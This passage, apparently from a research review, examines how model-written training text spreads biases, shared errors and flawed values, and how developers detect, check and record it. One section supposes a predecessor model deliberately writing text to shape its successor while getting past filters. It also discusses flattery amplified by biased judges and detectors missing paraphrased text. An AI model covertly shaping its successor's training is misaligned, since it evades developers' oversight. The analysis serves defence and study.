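There is also a theoretical argument that biases must grow. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) treats successive models as a chain of learners that each combine new data with the same prior assumptions. Guo and colleagues cite an older proof that such a chain ends up reflecting those assumptions, whatever data it started with.

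For example, suppose every model starts with a built-in estimate that 80% of nurses are women, and its output reflects one-tenth this estimate and nine-tenths its training data. If the first model trains on human text in which 60% of nurses are women, it will write text in which 62% are. If each later model trains only on the previous model's text, the figure will rise toward 80%. If 60% of each later model's data is human text and the rest comes from the previous model, the figure will level off at about 63%.

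The bias can therefore grow only up to a limit, and human text keeps it well below that limit. The argument also fits fine-tuning better than pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from a base model that has already learned associations about nurses. Pretraining starts from random weights, which hold no such associations, although the model may learn a simple rule more easily than its exceptions.

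### Faults that many models share

A model can pick up another model's name. If its training data contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, it may give that name when asked what it is. Users of several models have reported such answers, but these anecdotes can't show how much of the training text came from the other model. Human-written web pages also mention the best-known chatbots far more often than a new one, so a base model might give the same name without having been trained on any of their output. Post-training can correct the name with a few examples while leaving the other assistant's style in place.

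Shared factual errors would matter more. Suppose three models each get 2% of a set of questions wrong, and a developer takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, two or more models will be wrong on about 0.12% of the questions. If all three learned the same wrong answers from one generator, the majority will be wrong on 2%. If half of each model's errors come from the shared source, the majority will be wrong on about 1%, so about half the benefit of voting disappears.

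Nemotron 3 Ultra, Motif 3, Olmo 3 and EngGPT2 come from four different developers but could share errors inherited from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which wrote some of the training text for each. The developers used different datasets and mixed them with a great deal of other text, so it isn't clear how many errors the four models share, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Studies of political bias offer some evidence that many generators can share the same faults. *Fair or Framed* (Yoo and Shin) analysed 10,850 news articles written by seven language models and found a persistent left-leaning bias. Neutral articles were rare even when the models were given balanced opinions to work from. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) compared 2,100 human-written articles with 56,700 generated ones. Among the nine models used,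 the instruction-tuned ones showed a consistent political bias, unlike the base models.

Mixing text from all of these models wouldn't necessarily cancel out the lean. That lean is also opposite to the bias that grew in the GPT-2 and Llama experiments, so training on model output doesn't always push a model's politics in the same direction.

### Misaligned text, by accident or on purpose

A predecessor with bad values could pass them on without meaning to. One harmful answer in the study by Roe and colleagues advises someone to put a whole work bonus into a single technology start-up. A filter would have trouble telling that from ordinary bad advice. In their document experiments with a 32-billion-weight model, this kind of misalignment grew in some runs with 30 documents per round, but stayed level or faded in runs with 50.

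A predecessor might also write text on purpose to shape its successor. It would need some idea of which of its outputs will become training data, and the text would have to get through the developer's filters. There seems to be no published case of a model doing this. The results on amplification are only partly reassuring here, because a deliberate influence wouldn't have to grow as long as it persisted or each generation wrote it into the data again. A model could also concentrate its influence on subjects where little human text exists, rather than spreading it evenly like random errors.

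*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that small amounts of harmful training text can affect a model's behaviour out of proportion to their size, and that synthetic corpora are usually too large to audit in full.

### Would a flaw in values behave like a factual error?

Other pages contradict factual errors, and developers can often check the answers, which helps keep these errors from passing to a successor. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained models on logic expressions the models had generated, which a program can verify. The output stayed correct over the generations, even as its variety declined.

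Fairness and tact have no such check, and a model that judges them may have the same flaw as the model that wrote the text. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that all six models tested favoured their own output. Revising their own work made it more fluent but increased the favouritism. Accurate feedback from outside reduced it.

A biased judge can make an otherwise stable trait more common with each new model. Suppose half of a generator's answers flatter the user, and the judge keeps 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others. Flattering answers then make up 60% of the selected answers. If each new model trains only on selected answers, the figure rises to 69% in the second round and 77% in the third. Human text limits flaws in values, as it does factual errors. If 60% of the training text is human and half of that is flattering, the figure levels off at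 about 56%.

It can do so only where people have written about the same kind of situation. People have written a lot about flattery, but much less about what an AI system should do when it finds a mistake in its own instructions or helps train its replacement. If predecessors write most of the text on those subjects, a × g in the error equation comes closest to 1 there.

However, developers write down many of the values they want models to have and teach them again in each model's post-training, which could correct a flaw before it reaches the next generation. Some flaws in values are also easy to recognise. Most people would agree that an assistant shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so a developer can test for blackmail much as it would test for a factual error.

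Mistakes are harder to identify on questions where reasonable people disagree. Wang, Cai and colleagues treat an even split between left- and right-leaning articles as unbiased, but that is a convention, and people in another country or decade would put the middle somewhere else. Nobody can say what the human error rate h is for such questions. Researchers can measure how far a chain of models has moved from its starting point, but people would still have to decide whether the movement was a mistake.

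## How can developers detect, check and limit model-written text?

Developers can check model-written text fairly well when a program can test the answer, as in much of mathematics and code. For history, advice and values, they have to rely on human readers or on other models, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Detectors keep some unwanted text out of a web crawl but miss a good deal of it. Developers can find out how one model's text affects another by comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the text and one without, but this is expensive.

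### Detecting single documents

Some detectors learn from examples that people have labelled as human- or AI-written. Others, called zero-shot detectors, need no labelled examples and instead use existing language models to measure how predictable a text is, because generated text tends to consist of tokens to which models assign high probability. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes one zero-shot detector, Binoculars, which compares the scores of two closely related models to help correct for subjects that make any text predictable.

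Commercial detectors can do very well in small tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would get all 200 human texts right about one time in twenty. Filtering with that detector would remove 15 billion tokens from every trillion tokens of human text.

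Ordinary web pages seem to be harder for detectors to classify than benchmark texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark, but they flagged a higher share of the web crawls that served as a human-written control. Some of the excess could be real AI text in those crawls. The rate of missed AI text is even harder to estimate, because it depends on which model wrote the text, and some available test sets contain only output from 2023-era models.

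Setting a detector to flag less human text by mistake also makes it miss more AI text. The detector in *NormDetect* (2026) wrongly flags only 0.1% of human text but misses half of the machine-written text in its tests. Some of that text was deliberately disguised, for example by paraphrasing, so undisguised text may be easier to catch. A developer cleaning a crawl can tolerate more false alarms than a review site can, because each one removes a page of training data rather than a customer's account. But false alarms may be more common in some kinds of writing, such as contracts or medical notes, than in blog posts, and filtering would then remove a larger share of that writing.

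### How Microsoft AI removes AI-written pages

Microsoft AI mostly judges whole websites rather than individual pages. Its web crawl began with about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 794 billion remained after filters for company policy, adult content, blocklisted sites and overlap with its PDF collection. The company scores pages with its own AI-content detector, and people then inspect websites to find those with a lot of AI-written text. It removes these sites entirely.

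A mediocre detector is more useful when it is applied to whole sites instead of single pages. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages. On a human-written site with 1,000 pages, it will flag about 20, and hardly ever more than 40, if its mistakes are independent. A site of that size with 500 flagged pages therefore stands out. But pages on one site often share a style, so the detector may wrongly flag many of them together, which is a good reason for a person to check the site before removing it from the training data.

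This procedure will miss a chatbot's answer on a forum where people wrote almost everything else. It will also lose the human-written pages on any site it removes. Microsoft AI's description gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much AI text got through. The web pages go up to September 2025, when many sites would already have contained AI text. The public GitHub code goes up to June 2025. The description lists filters that catch files software tools generate automatically, but no detector for code that AI assistants wrote.

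The rule that models may only keep or remove source text is much easier to enforce. For science and mathematics, a program splits each page into sections, keeping equations and code blocks separate, and a language model labels each section "keep" or "remove". The program then assembles the page from the kept sections. If a model returns edited text instead of labels, a developer could get a similar guarantee by checking that every passage appears in the original in the same order, though this check could miss harmful omissions.

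### Testing a whole corpus

Myakala and colleagues propose SynthSentry, a method that estimates whether a collection contains model-written text without classifying each document. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly frequency falls from common phrases to rare ones, and how much three small language models differ in the predictability scores they give each document. Generated text should have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and smaller differences between the scores.

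The program averages each statistic over the collection and measures its distance from a sample of text that predates widespread chatbot use:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the collection's three values, μ holds their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how they vary together in clean text. If the three values vary independently, s is the ordinary distance measured in standard deviations, so a collection whose values are 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the averages scores 3.

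The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the documents used to set the threshold. When the researchers set it from the same 15 documents they had used to estimate the averages, aiming for 5% false alarms, the method wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold from a separate pool of 100 clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every category. However, apart from the source code, these samples came from templates, not from real contracts or medical notes.

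In another small test, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. Each comparison used 12 documents of each kind. When the researchers used the statistics to rank collections by how much synthetic text they contained, vocabulary alone worked slightly better than all three statistics together. The synthetic text in that test was crude and repetitive, so the result may not apply to fluent text from a current model.

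Removing the highest-scoring parts of a collection didn't improve the model trained on it. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% synthetic and fine-tuned a small model on it. The model learned nearly all the facts without any removal, which left little room for improvement. Removing 75% of the collection also deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell.

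Computing time is another obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens with all three language models took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours on a single processor core. Using them only in borderline cases cut that time by about 62%. Graphics chips would be faster, but the researchers didn't have any to test. The method also needs clean human text of the same kind for comparison, which may not exist for very recent subjects.

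### Why an imperfect checker can be enough

When a developer generates text on purpose, it already knows that a model wrote it and needs to find out whether the text is any good. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that a checker can help even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a generator gets a fraction p of its answers wrong, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if

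(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For example, a generator might get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A checker that keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones leaves 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones. With unlimited data of this kind, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate, because it learns the majority answer for each kind of question. If most of the remaining answers were wrong, it would get every question wrong. Without a checker, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate, so the generator's error rate must be below 50% for the classifier to learn the right answers.

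A language model may not benefit as much, because if it samples answers in the proportions it has learned, it will still be wrong 43% of the time in this example. The theory also assumes that the checker's mistakes on different examples are independent.

In one experiment, a model trained to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix, could often produce a good answer but often failed to select it. Its answer was within 1% of the correct one on about 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate only 19% of the time.

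They then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without selection, the new model was worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data as the generator had learned from. Selecting answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new model matched the generator when the checker kept every right answer and slightly over half of the wrong ones. By the condition above, this checker should have failed, since about two-thirds of the answers it kept would still have been wrong. The wrong numbers probably did less harm than the theory predicts because they were scattered, while the right answers all followed the same rule.

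In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of human-written summaries and had it summarise news articles. They then selected from its summaries in different ways and trained a new copy of Llama 2 on each selection. Choosing the eighth of these summaries that best matched the human ones gave better results than training on the entire human set. Choosing with Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random and worse than choosing with Llama 2 itself. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not necessarily better at picking out good ones. However, both models selected the summaries that were most predictable to them, so the experiment doesn't show how well Llama 3 would judge accuracy if asked to.

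### Repeated rounds with an answer key

Most developers care about more than one round of training. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on its own answers to problems whose correct answers were known. In one version, they also added answers to the problems that the model kept getting wrong. These added answers came from the original Gemma model, which got many attempts at each problem, and some were incorrect.

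| Training data | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Model's answers, unselected | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Model's correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers plus extra answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Keeping only correct answers turned a decline into a gain, and in mathematics it worked as well as training on human solutions. The extra answers helped further in mathematics but made little difference in coding, which had only 374 training problems.

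*Escaping Collapse* also proves that such a process can approach perfect accuracy even if most of the extra answers are wrong. If the outside source is right on at least a fraction β of the problems the model fails, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/β. But the proof assumes that the quality check is always correct and that the model can fit its training data exactly.

A set of questions can be poorly chosen even if all the answers are correct. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on its own questions strengthened some skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and weakened others, such as algebra. Their method, KITE, writes new questions about the model's weak skills and keeps those on which the model's plausible answers moderately disagree.

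Five rounds of KITE raised Llama 3 8B's average score on four benchmarks from 43.5% to 45.2%. Training on the human data alone gave 44.6%, and a simpler way of generating questions gave 43.9%. With another Llama model, KITE kept improving scores for nine rounds, but by less each time. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked and standardised the answers for every method, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger outside model. The experiments also used fine-tuning, and pretraining covers far more subjects than any list of weak skills.

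### When the checker has the same blind spots

Much other text can't be checked against a known answer. In history, a developer can check a date or a quotation against human-written sources, but no source settles how much weight to give each cause of a war. Whether advice is good depends on the person receiving it, and its results may take years to appear. Answers to questions of value are at least as hard to check.

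Developers often use a language model to check model-written text. If the checker is the generator itself or a closely related model, it may share the generator's misconceptions and miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a generator gets 20% of its claims wrong, half through random slips and half through misconceptions that the checker shares. The checker keeps 95% of both the correct claims and the misconceptions, but only 5% of the slips. Among the claims it keeps, the total error rate falls to about 12%, but the share of misconceptions rises from 10% to about 11%. A developer who looks only at the total error rate would think the checker was working well and miss the rise in misconceptions.

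Over many rounds of checking and retraining, a model's estimates can come to reflect the checker's bias instead of the evidence. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for linear regression. Suppose the true value is 50, but the checker accepts values between 43 and 63, a range centred on 53. A generator that starts at 60 will improve as its estimate moves towards 53, but one that starts at 51 will get worse because it also moves towards 53. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate moves, but the estimate still ends at 53.

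This tradeoff can still be worthwhile when the generator starts out weak. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, using a checker to remove poor images. The final digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the digits got much worse.

Checkers therefore need some information that didn't come from the generator, such as human labels on a sample. For example, Microsoft AI used a Qwen3 model as a judge to select web pages about code, and tuned the judge's instructions with about 2,000 human labels. A second model from another developer can also help, though it may have learned from some of the same synthetic data. The best sample for human review would include text that every model accepted, since shared mistakes won't show up as disagreements.

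### Mixing and keeping records

Keeping old human text limits the damage from mistakes that get past the checks. Developers can also give older text more weight. In Amin and colleagues' 2026 theory, if the first batch is entirely human and 90% of each later batch is synthetic, developers can count each later batch a tenth as much as the first. Their equations then give an error after ten rounds of about 92% of the first round's, compared with 112% when every batch counts equally. Developers need to know only when they collected each batch and roughly how much of it is synthetic, not which documents are synthetic.

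However, too much weight on old text would leave a model out of date, so a developer would have to use this method sparingly for fast-changing subjects such as software.

Using several generators helps only where they differ. To find those differences, a developer needs to record which model wrote each synthetic document. A useful record would also include the source page and its date, the generator's exact version, the prompt, and any model that checked the result. If one generator is later found to systematically misread medical notes, the developer can find every document it wrote and leave them out of the next training run.

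Such records won't remove what a finished model has already learned. They are also easily lost when data moves between companies, so they need to stay attached to each document, even when it is later rewritten.

### Training matched models

Even good checks on documents can miss a trait that shows up only in the model trained on them, so a developer may need to compare two models that are trained the same way except that only one sees a generator's text. Replacing that text with the human originals shows the effect of rewriting in general, while replacing it with another generator's rewrites isolates the effects particular to the first generator.

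Microsoft AI already runs similar comparisons for capabilities. To measure the value of one data source, it raises that source to half of the training mix and trains a model from scratch. When deciding on the final recipe, it tests the source within the full mix at several model sizes. It illustrated the trade-offs between mixtures by training 183 models on 61 mixtures at three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. These tests measure how well the models predict unseen text, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become more flattering or more willing to deceive.

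A developer could ask the same matched models questions about dispositions twice, first as base models and then after identical post-training. The first test shows what came from pretraining, and the second shows what lasts through post-training or appears only after it. The questions should cover related traits as well as the generator's known faults.

Detecting small differences between models takes many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 5% to 6%, a developer would need to ask each model about 8,000 independent questions.

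Tice and colleagues estimated a cost of roughly $35,000 for each of their 6.9-billion-weight models. At that price, one matched pair would cost about $70,000. Three pairs, to allow for chance differences between runs, would cost about $210,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Training Trinity Large's base model took nearly 60 times as much computation as one of those models, so a second copy would cost about $2 million at the same price per operation. Starting both models from the same checkpoint and varying only the midtraining data would be cheaper, but it would miss anything the generator contributed earlier.

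### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can't run matched comparisons without knowing which generators a developer used. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary includes a question about whether the developer generated synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else do so. If so, the developer has to state the type of data, such as text or images, and name any generators that are on the market. The template also covers other generators, including the developer's own unreleased models.

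These answers could reveal which earlier models helped to train a new one, but not how much each wrote, because the template has no question about the synthetic share. The question also doesn't cover chatbot text collected by web crawlers. Synthetic text in public datasets may be hard to spot too, because developers list those datasets in a different part of the form. A developer that used NVIDIA's collections, as Motif 3's developer did, could name them there without mentioning that Qwen3 wrote some of the text.

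Some technical reports already go further than the template in certain details. Poolside gives the synthetic share of Laguna XS.2's training data, and NVIDIA names the models that generated text for several of its datasets. To estimate one model's influence on another, an outsider would need to know each dataset's synthetic share, which models generated it, and how many times the new model trained on that dataset.
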